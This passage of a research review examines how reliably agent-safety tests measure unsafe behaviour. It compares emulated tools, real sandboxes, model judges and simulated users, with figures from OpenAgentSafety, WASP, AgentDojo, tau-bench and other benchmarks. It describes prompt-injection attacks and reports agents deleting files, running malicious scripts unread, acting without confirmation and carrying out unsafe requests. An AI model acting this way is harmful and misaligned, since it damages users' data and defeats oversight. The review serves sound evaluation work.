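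In the same study, a model answering its own queries often failed on a single attempt to recall facts it had learned. Before any of this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that searched its own memory answered about 35% of one set of questions correctly in a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per question, it produced at least one right answer for 87.2% of the questions. The problem is harder for an emulated server, because no amount of sampling will recover a fact about a particular company's billing program that the model never learned. Fan and colleagues measured question answering, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent will delete something it shouldn't.

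*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* tested a different overlap, in which OpenAI's o4-mini both emulated the tools and judged whether each training run succeeded. The agent was a Qwen model. After this training, it solved 64.7% of the two-application tasks in OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, and 34.5% of the three-application tasks, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% after training in the benchmark's own environment. If o4-mini's invented replies had badly distorted its scoring, the agent should have learned the wrong lessons and done worse. That inference is limited because the emulator's prompt included the task's test data, so o4-mini did not have to invent everything. Its replies also explained failures in more detail than the benchmark's fixed error messages, for instance by pointing out that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and this richer feedback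 may have helped enough to outweigh errors in the scoring.

### Blind spots that all three models share

An emulated test misses a hazard if the emulator leaves it out, the agent doesn't check for it and the judge doesn't flag it. Suppose each model misses a certain kind of hazard in 20% of scenarios. All three miss it together in 0.8% of scenarios if their errors are independent, but in 20% if their blind spots are identical. Human reviewers see only the cases that the test flags, so these misses lower recall without affecting precision, and a high confirmation rate is no evidence against a shared blind spot.

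There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes, including models from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, where one sentence could follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent information the panel contained, he used

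effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

The errors also leaned toward "contradiction". Models wrongly gave that answer in 51% of the confusions on the pairs that every model got wrong, though it was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation, and a separate task, choosing the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes.

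In an emulated test, choosing the emulator, agent and judge from three different model families is sensible but doesn't make their errors independent. The correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so some combinations are much better than others. Adding more judges helps little, and no judge can recover a fact that the emulator left out of the transcript.

EnvSimBench suggests that models may share a blind spot for side effects, which are often what makes an agent's action unsafe. All seven models it tested, from seven developers, had trouble with side effects when they emulated tools. If the same models also ignored side effects when acting and judging, the test would be least reliable at detecting these unsafe actions. Liu and colleagues tested the models only as emulators, so it is still conjecture that the problem extends to the other roles.

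### Judges that prefer familiar text

The judge's preference has the most direct evidence of the three mechanisms, though that evidence comes from chat answers and other short texts. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whether or not they wrote it. This would explain why a judge favors its own output, and would also lead it to favor output from closely related models.

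Awuni and colleagues tested for such family preference by having each model family judge answers from every pair of families, with 9,312 judgments in all. No model judged its own answers. The better measure of bias compares the support a family's answers get from that family's judge with the support they get from the other judges. By this measure, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none. Those figures mostly reflect quality, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the set and Yi the weakest.

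Familiarity accounts for some of this, but how much is uncertain. When Awuni and colleagues added the judge's log-probabilities to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They caution against reading this as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, since something else could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and better in its view. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges choosing between answers in different languages, found only a weak correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. The judges still favoured English after controlling for the difference in perplexity.

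Self-preference also varies by model family, so a tester can't assume that one correction will work for all judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues did find a preference in Llama, but it was the smallest of the four they measured.

Applying these results to safety tests is conjecture, because a safety judge usually decides whether a single trajectory contains a failure, rather than picking the better of two answers, and that trajectory contains text from both the agent and the emulator. A judge that favors the agent's familiar reasoning might clear unsafe runs, which would lower recall. A judge that finds a related emulator's inventions especially believable might accept a disaster that no real tool would have reported, which would lower precision. A script that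 inspects a sandbox after the run has no such bias, but it can't check an emulator that keeps no state. By Li and colleagues' count, 28 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks score runs with rules or state checks, and 7 rely on a model as judge.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

To find out whether using an agent and emulator from the same model family distorts failure rates, testers could run every agent on the same tasks with every emulator and with a real sandbox. The results for two families might look like this, again with invented failure rates.

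| | Emulator from family A | Emulator from family B | Real sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from family A | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Agent from family B | 27% | 23% | 30% |

With real tools, agent A is safer than agent B by 3 points. If each developer tested its agent with its own emulator, agent A would look safer by 7 points. If both agents were tested with emulator A, agent A would look safer by 11 points, and if both were tested with emulator B, agent B would look safer by 5.

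Neither row nor column alone isolates the effect of a shared family. Agent A might fail less with emulator A because that emulator is lenient towards everyone. It might fail less than agent B because it is the better agent. The statistical term for what remains after removing both influences is an interaction. Write the failure rate of agent *i* with emulator *j* as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eⱼ + γᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *a* the agent's general tendency to fail, *e* the emulator's general severity and γ the interaction. In the table, the same-family pairs average 19.5% and the mixed pairs 27.5%. Both averages include each agent and each emulator once, so the general tendencies cancel and the difference of 8 points comes from the interaction.

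Sandbox runs are needed to find out which pairings of agent and emulator give wrong failure rates. They aren't needed to detect an interaction, because each agent has a single sandbox rate that is the same for every emulator. In this example the mixed pairs are closer to the real rates, but the data could equally show that unfamiliar emulators confuse agents and inflate their failure rates. The sandbox runs would also provide the precision and recall of every pairing.

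Further variations could separate the three mechanisms. To test the judge's preference, testers could give the stored trajectories to judges from every family, which requires no new runs. For predictability, Awuni and colleagues recommend varying how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed. In an agent test, a coded mock could determine the facts of each reply, and models from different families could only put those facts into words. Any family effect that remained would have to come from the wording. If the effect disappeared, the cause would more likely be what the emulators invent or leave out. To test for blind spots, testers could plant known hazards and record which ones each model misses as emulator, agent and judge.

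One existing comparison covers a small part of this design. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* used GPT-5 and o4-mini to write 15,000 training trajectories each for the same Qwen model. The choice barely affected results on office tasks. On simulated customer service, the Qwen model scored 40.2% for retail and 30% for airlines when trained on GPT-5's trajectories, compared with 28.7% and 20% when trained on o4-mini's. The choice of emulator can therefore matter much more in one domain than in another. Both emulating models came from OpenAI and there was only one agent, so the comparison can't show whether an emulator's effect depends on which agent it is paired with. The emulating models also wrote whole trajectories, including the agent's part.

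The full experiment is feasible. With four families and failure rates near 25%, about 110 runs per pairing would give an 80% chance of detecting an average family effect of 6.7 points, the size Awuni and colleagues found in judges. That comes to 1,760 runs in emulators and 440 in real sandboxes, if the runs are independent. Estimating the effect for a single family would take about three times as many runs. Since all pairings use the same tasks, the analysis should treat runs on the same task as related. Testers should also decide before the experiment whether to measure the effect in percentage points or in odds, because agents with very different failure rates can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other.

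## What real sandboxes run, and whether their results match emulated ones

Testers need runs with real tools as a reference to correct a failure rate measured with emulated tools. Even a sandbox with real software is an imperfect reference, because testers still invent its files, accounts and people, and the failure rate depends on how they count and score the runs.

### Inside OpenAgentSafety

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) presents 356 tasks that run in a real sandbox. Each task comes as a Docker image, a package of software and files that runs as an isolated container. The agent works through OpenHands, an open-source program that connects a language model to a Unix shell, a file system, a Python interpreter and a web browser. After the run, a Python script checks the container for a specific harm, such as a missing protected file or confidential data in a public place.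 In one example of data loss, which closely resembles the disk-space run, the agent deletes critical system files while reducing disk use.

A task called *misleading-task* gives the agent a malicious script that erases data, which the agent can discover only by opening the file. Most models ran the script without looking; only Claude models read it first. In the container, the agent reads the same real file that the shell runs, whereas an emulator would have to invent both the text and the commands and keep them consistent.

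Other parts of the benchmark are artificial. The websites are local copies of OwnCloud (file sharing), GitLab (code hosting) and Plane (issue tracking), filled with documents and projects made for the test. GPT-4o plays the colleagues and customers, whom the agent contacts through a chat tool built for the benchmark, so the chat tool works like an emulated tool. In one task, GPT-4o plays Mark, a sales director who wants the agent to delete two departments' lines from a budget spreadsheet. Mark has no clearance for this, and his instructions suggest describing the result as just a "preview version". The spreadsheet is a real file, but whether the agent edits it depends partly on how persuasively GPT-4o writes.

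The 356 tasks also contain only about 80 distinct problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, along with the scripts that check them. GPT-4o then varied the social setting and characters while keeping the central problem and tools, and the researchers reviewed the results.

Some benchmarks run real agent software with simulated tools. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, three frameworks that companies use to run agents in production. A language model wrote the tools' replies when it generated the scenarios, so the benchmark can reveal faults in the agent software but can't show what a real service would have done.

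### Different failure rates from the same runs

OpenAgentSafety's headline result is that models behave unsafely in 49% to 73% of tasks, excluding runs in which the agent got stuck before it reached the dangerous part, typically because it couldn't log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. GPT-4.1, which judged the runs, classified 35–49% of all runs as stuck. The table gives the unsafe rate with and without these runs, and the rate measured by the scripts that inspect the container.

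| Model | Stalled runs | Unsafe, all runs (judge) | Unsafe, without stalled runs (judge) | Unsafe, without stalled runs (script) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 29.6% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.6% | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 34.3% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 33.5% | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 32.1% | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 36.2% | 65.8% | 32.6% |
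| o3-mini | 43.3% | 41.3% | 72.7% | 32.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer than GPT-5 over all runs, but clearly less safe when stalled runs are excluded, because it got stuck in almost half of its runs and often behaved badly in the rest. The rate of unsafe behavior over all runs is more relevant to how much harm an agent would do with its present abilities, while the rate without stalled runs is more relevant to what it does once it has the opportunity. Excluding stalled runs still gives an imperfect comparison, because the models get stuck on different tasks and are therefore compared on different sets of tasks.

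The scripts rank the models differently from the judge. By the scripts' count, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the least safe models and o3-mini is marginally the safest, while the judge rates o3-mini the worst. The scripts detect only harm that has happened, whereas the judge also counts unsafe attempts that the agent didn't finish. More capable models probably finish more of what they attempt, which would raise the rate of harm the scripts detect for them.

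The judge, GPT-4.1, also misses many failures. Two human experts reviewed a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs and labeled 71.7% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labeled only 35.9% unsafe. The experts found that 20.7% of the runs had stalled, compared with 42.4% for the judge. GPT-4.1 often labeled a run as stalled because of a tool error, even when the agent went on to reach the dangerous part. It also missed cases where the agent never agreed to an unsafe request in words but carried it out anyway. Using a real sandbox doesn't prevent these judging errors, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat their published rates as lower bounds because of them.

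### Agents too weak to do harm

An agent that gets stuck can look safe, as is especially clear in tests of prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. The WASP benchmark tests web-browsing agents against these attacks. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), it has 37 ordinary tasks for measuring usefulness and 84 combinations of task and attack for measuring security.

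WASP scores attacks in two ways, which *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines. The intermediate score counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task at any point. The end-to-end score counts it only if the agent completes the attacker's task. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites success rates between 16% and 86% for WASP, and Li and colleagues identify the 86% as partial success. They also report that WASP's developers call the state of agent security "security by incompetence", meaning that agents often begin to follow the planted instructions but can't carry them out.

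The share of attacks that cause harm is the product of two rates:

harm rate = diversion rate × completion rate once diverted.

Suppose attacks divert an agent in 60% of runs, and the agent then completes the attacker's task 20% of the time. The harm rate is 12%. Safety training halves the diversion rate to 30% in a newer version, but that version is also much better at using websites and completes 90% of the tasks it is diverted to. Its harm rate is 27%, more than twice as high, even though it resists attacks better. A low end-to-end harm rate can therefore rise with the next model, and testers need the diversion rate to see this in advance.

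An emulated test is likely to measure the diversion rate more reliably than the completion rate. Diversion shows up in the agent's own tool calls, which an emulated test records as accurately as a real one. Completion depends on whether a website accepts a login, a form or a command, which an emulator can easily get wrong. A wrong reply earlier in the run could affect both rates.

Scoring rules can make weak agents look safe in other ways. *Heads of Security* also runs agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in email, banking, travel and office work. It stops a run that exceeds a length limit and counts both the user's task and the attack as failed, so an agent can appear secure because its runs are too long. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that agents can finish an ordinary WASP task without reading the text that contains the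 attack. A pass in that case is little evidence that the agent would have resisted the attack.

### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behavior?

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks and classed 34 as sandboxed, four as containerized, one as live and one as emulated by a language model. They conclude that the more realistic benchmarks "consistently report higher unsafe rates" than less realistic ones that test similar risks. If this were a general effect of the environment, emulated tests would tend to understate how dangerous agents are.

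Some of the classifications are doubtful. WASP is the only benchmark classed as live, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes its GitLab and Reddit sites as simulated, which would make it a sandbox. Li and colleagues class AgentDojo as containerized, but their summary of the 45 surveyed works lists its environment as a simulation of tool use. The two most realistic classes contain only five benchmarks, so moving one or two would noticeably change any pattern.

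The main evidence for the claim is a pair of figures. OpenAgentSafety found unsafe behavior in 50–86% of tasks with harmless requests, and ToolEmu, with its emulated tools, found failures 23.9% of the time. These figures come from different benchmarks, and the environment is only one of several differences:

- **Models.** The 23.9% belongs to the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, while 50–86% is the range across all seven models in OpenAgentSafety. ToolEmu's results also predate all seven.
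- **Tasks.** The two benchmarks use different test cases, and the range for OpenAgentSafety covers only tasks in which the user means no harm. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, behaved unsafely in 85.7% of these but in only 30% of tasks with a malicious user.
- **Denominators.** OpenAgentSafety's range leaves out stalled runs, which raises the percentages.
- **Scoring.** Each benchmark has its own model as judge, and human reviewers found about twice as many unsafe GPT-4o runs in OpenAgentSafety as its judge did.

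Comparing other figures from the same data gives very different gaps. The safest model in OpenAgentSafety behaved unsafely in 29.6% of all runs, about six points above ToolEmu's safest agent. The human reviewers' figure for GPT-4o, 71.7%, is 48 points above that same ToolEmu agent. Neither comparison is fair, but together they show how much the gap depends on how runs are counted and scored.

Benchmarks with simulated tools can also report high rates of unsafe behavior. Agent-SafetyBench runs 2,000 cases in simulated environments, and Li and colleagues report that its 16 agents were safe only 30.4% of the time on average, or unsafe about 70% of the time. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools and found unsafe behavior in 47.1% of runs on average, with several models above 70%. In this test, another model plays a person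 who pressures the agent to overstep its authority, which may explain much of the high rate. Low realism therefore doesn't consistently go with low rates, but these are again comparisons between benchmarks, so they can't show that realism has no effect.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to "security by incompetence", arguing that agents look safe in less realistic tests because they lack the ability to cause harm. But OpenAgentSafety's agents got stuck in a realistic environment, largely because of real websites and logins. An emulated login is likely to succeed at once, which would let a weak agent reach the dangerous part of the task. An emulated test could therefore produce a *higher* unsafe rate for weak agents than a real sandbox, and the difference should shrink as agents get better at using software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues expect stalled runs to become less common as models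 improve.

### Four rankings of the same models

Li and colleagues also ran their own comparison of 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests from users. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents resist prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. If all four benchmarks measured one general kind of safety, they should rank the models in a similar order.

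To measure agreement, Li and colleagues use Kendall's W. For *m* rankings of *n* models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model *i*'s ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. Then, if there are no ties,

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ÷ (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same rank sum. For four random rankings, W averages 0.25. Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time (p = 0.94). They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model appears safer.

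This is useful evidence about safety benchmarks in general, but we can learn little from it about how emulated tools compare with real ones, because none of the four benchmarks uses a language model to emulate tools. The benchmarks also test different risks, and a model that refuses a criminal's request may still follow instructions hidden in an email. Their rankings might well disagree even if all four ran in the same sandbox.

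AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only pair that test the same risk, and their results conflict. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 1.00 on AgentDojo, which would mean every attack worked, but 0.00 on InjecAgent, with no successes in 50 attacks. Grok 4.20 looks like the safest model on AgentDojo, but it has the worst scores of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent use different attacks, but that alone is an unlikely explanation for such a large gap in three strong models.

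The AgentDojo results may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculate attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which is correct if a security score of 1 means that the agent resisted the attack. If it means that the attack succeeded, the calculation reverses every result. It is unconfirmed which meaning applies, so the AgentDojo figures are not a sound basis for calling any of these models safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues cite the similar model rankings in four of AgentDojo's settings as evidence that the perfect scores reflect real vulnerability, but reversed scores would also agree across settings.

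The claim that the four rankings are unrelated also depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores, which is unconfirmed. Recalculating W from the published scores, with shared ranks for tied models and the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19. The published value is 0.10, and the difference may come from how ties are treated, since ten of the 11 models score zero on InjecAgent. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises the recalculated W to about 0.56, which is moderate agreement.

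InjecAgent contributes little to the ranking. The full benchmark has 1,054 test cases, and InjecAgent reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of them, or 47% with stronger attack prompts. Li and colleagues used 50 cases with the stronger prompts because most of the newer models scored near zero with the standard ones. Even with the stronger prompts, only Llama 4 Maverick was vulnerable at a substantial rate, 42%, and the calculation of W excludes it because it has no AgentHarm result.

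### The same scenarios in two environments

There is little evidence from running the same tasks with both emulated and real tools. RAS-Eval, a 2025 security benchmark with 80 basic test cases and 75 tools, could provide some because it supports both simulated and real tool execution. Using this benchmark, Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 73.4% and an average drop of 36.8% in task completion under attack. These averages don't separate simulated from real execution, so they can't show whether the two give similar results.

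The Gecko experiment compared emulated tools with coded mocks on the same tasks, but the agent's solutions were already fixed and the experiment measured task completion. In a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, agents were free to act and the scoring included safety. However, that test compared coded mocks with local and live services, and neither institute used a language model to emulate tools. The two experiments therefore leave open whether an agent shows the same safety failures with an emulator as in a real sandbox.

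*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the joint test. Each institute designed six scenarios in which an agent handles sensitive information during routine work, and both institutes ran all 12. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the agent's company is considering suing the other, which only internal staff may know. Each institute tested the same three unnamed models ten times per scenario. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs for both institutes.

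Each scenario has 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. A safety criterion counts only if the agent got far enough for it to apply. If the agent never sends an email, for instance, the judge doesn't credit it with keeping secrets out of the email. This makes weak agents less likely to look safe. The table shows the share of runs that met every applicable criterion.

| Scenarios from | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's setup | Fully safe, Korea's setup | Fully correct, Singapore's setup | Fully correct, Korea's setup |
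|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Korea | A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Korea | B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Korea | C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

The safety results from the two setups are fairly close, differing by at most 7.5 points. Model B is the safest in both setups on both sets of scenarios, while models A and C swap places on Singapore's scenarios. Correctness varies more, by up to 23 points. The safety results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use mocks to compare the safety of models, but each percentage comes from only 50 to 60 runs. The margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% is therefore about 18 points either way, and a real gap of 15 or 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

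Two setups can also produce similar totals but differ on individual scenarios. Across all six of Singapore's scenarios, Model C acted fully correctly and safely in 26.7% of runs in Korea's setup and 23.3% in Singapore's. In one of those scenarios, the agent prepares the onboarding of new employees from files that contain passwords and health information. There, the rates were 80% in Korea's setup and no more than 40% in Singapore's. Each setup ran this scenario only ten times, which is too few to conclude much from this one difference.

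Agents also got less far in Korea's setup. For all three models and both sets of scenarios, a larger share of the safety criteria never applied because the agent hadn't taken the relevant action. The gap was largest for model C on Korea's scenarios, where the share was 19.1% in Korea's setup and 2.5% in Singapore's. Live services may have been harder to use than mocks. Singapore also excluded 17 runs on Korea's scenarios because they hit its step limit, which could explain part of the gap on those scenarios. It excluded no runs on its own scenarios for this reason, and there was still a smaller gap.

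The setups differed in more than their tools. Singapore's agents spoke with the simulated user in alternating turns, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore allowed 60 steps per run, and Korea allowed 150 messages. The institutes also built their agent software separately. But the tools differed less than the labels suggest, because both setups included locally installed services. The clearest contrast is in Slack, the workplace messaging service, because Korea connected its agents to a real workspace.

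As a result, neither the similar safety rates nor the different correctness rates prove how accurate the mocks were. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the tests to see whether the findings would hold up in independently built ones. An institute could measure the effect of the tools alone by swapping them while keeping its own agent software, simulated user and limits. The swap should be fairly easy, because both institutes connected their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Adding an emulator as a third set of tools would provide the missing comparison.

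## Simulated users, and environments that are too helpful or too hostile

In the joint test by Singapore and Korea, as in many agent tests, a language model played the user who gives the agent its task. A simulated user can distort a result even if every tool is real, because its messages determine what the agent finds out and is allowed to do. Tools can also distort results, either because they are more helpful than real software or because testers set them up to cause trouble. The evidence on simulated users is good and comes from people and models doing the same tasks, but it concerns task success, and its implications for safety are mostly inferred.

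### What a simulated user controls

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The tools are coded mocks that read and change a small database, and GPT-4 plays the customer. GPT-4's prompt contains an instruction that the agent never sees, followed by the conversation so far. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". GPT-4 answers each of the agent's messages as the customer until it writes a signal that ends the run.

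The agent learns Mei's preferences only from these messages. It also relies on them for corrections and for permission to act, since the shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. However, the simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls or their results, so it can object only to actions that the agent mentions. If the agent returns the wrong item without saying so, the simulated customer won't complain, whereas a real customer might notice the mistake in the confirmation email.

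A program scores each run by comparing the final database with the single correct result and checking that the agent gave the customer the required information. This works only if the instruction leads to one possible outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They also point out that an agent can pass after returning an item without the customer's confirmation. This is a serious gap for a safety test, because acting without permission may be the failure that testers are looking for.

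### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They gave all 165 τ-bench tasks to 451 paid participants, who played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then rated the agent. Three separate groups of participants covered the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. Because the agent and its tools stayed fixed, differences in the results come from the customer or from chance.

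The researchers summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in a User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, clarification (including expressions of doubt and questions), and reactions to errors. Each behavior score averages several measured rates. If a simulator shows a behavior at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, their agreement is

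100 × 2 min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

GPT-4o, for example, used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3%, which gives an agreement of about 48. Another score compares how the simulator and people rate the agent. The last score is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

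| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
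| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. UserLM-8B did worse than most general-purpose models, although its developers trained it specifically to imitate users.

People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details before the agent asked. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to become blunt or accusatory, whereas simulators often suggested another approach. GPT-4o changed strategy in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with the four specialised simulators,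 probably because they had trouble following complicated role instructions.

The index gives style as much weight as success rates, which may not suit every use. GPT-4o has one of the lowest style scores, but its calibration error of 0.096 is close to the 0.081 found between groups of people. A safety tester would care more about what the simulator discloses and objects to than about its politeness. The measurements of these behaviors are also rough, because the error-reaction score counts words and phrases in all turns without checking whether the agent had made an error.

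The comparison may also understate the gap between simulators and real customers, who are probably less orderly than the participants were. The participants were playing a role with nothing of their own at stake, and the researchers discarded conversations that failed a model-based check of role-playing quality.

In a small trial of 50 tasks, better prompting did not help overall. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

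### Similar averages can hide large errors

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant did four tasks from a pool of 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the pool, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%).

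The average success rate with the simulated customer is therefore 50% by design, close to the 45.2% measured with US participants. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation.

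Some of this error may come from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then count as a 0% task. Running these tasks again, even with the same simulated customer, would probably give a higher success rate. The 60% figure comes from only 15 runs, so its margin of error is about 25 points either way.

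The comparison between dialects avoids this problem, because every group drew on the same tasks and the researchers compared each group with the same simulated results. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 participants that age spoke African American Vernacular English. Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Their success rates were similar, from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, but their calibration errors, from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India, were higher than the 13.0 for young speakers of Standard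 American English.

Results also depend on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Simulators that don't follow their instructions

A simulated user may also fail to play the role the testers wrote. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures this separately from realism, so a model can score well without resembling any real customer. Seven models played the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent each time. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight checks per task based on the user's private instructions, and later graded the conversations. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of runs in which it passed every applicable check. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

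The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% when only the simulated user changed. Some of this difference may be chance, since each simulator did each task only once. The simulated user broke at least one of its own instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs.

The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, although the instructions told every simulator to wait. One simulator opened a conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, so a tester who looks at success rates is unlikely to notice it. It also changed the agent's behavior in successful runs, where the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

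Simulated users can also invent facts. In a telecom task, one said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never called the tool to do it, and airplane mode stayed on. The agent then has false information about the environment even though the tools work correctly. A mechanical check of the telecom runs found 54 in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, yet 23 of those had passed all of the grader's checks.

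### What this implies for safety

None of these three studies measures how often agents cause harm, so the effect on safety results has to be inferred. Suppose the user in the disk-space run knows that the billing program reads `exports_old`. If a simulated user mentions this at the start, the agent leaves the folder alone and the run counts as safe, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have looked for the billing program on its own. Since simulated users give more unprompted information than real users do, tests that rely on them would tend to underestimate failures caused by missing information.

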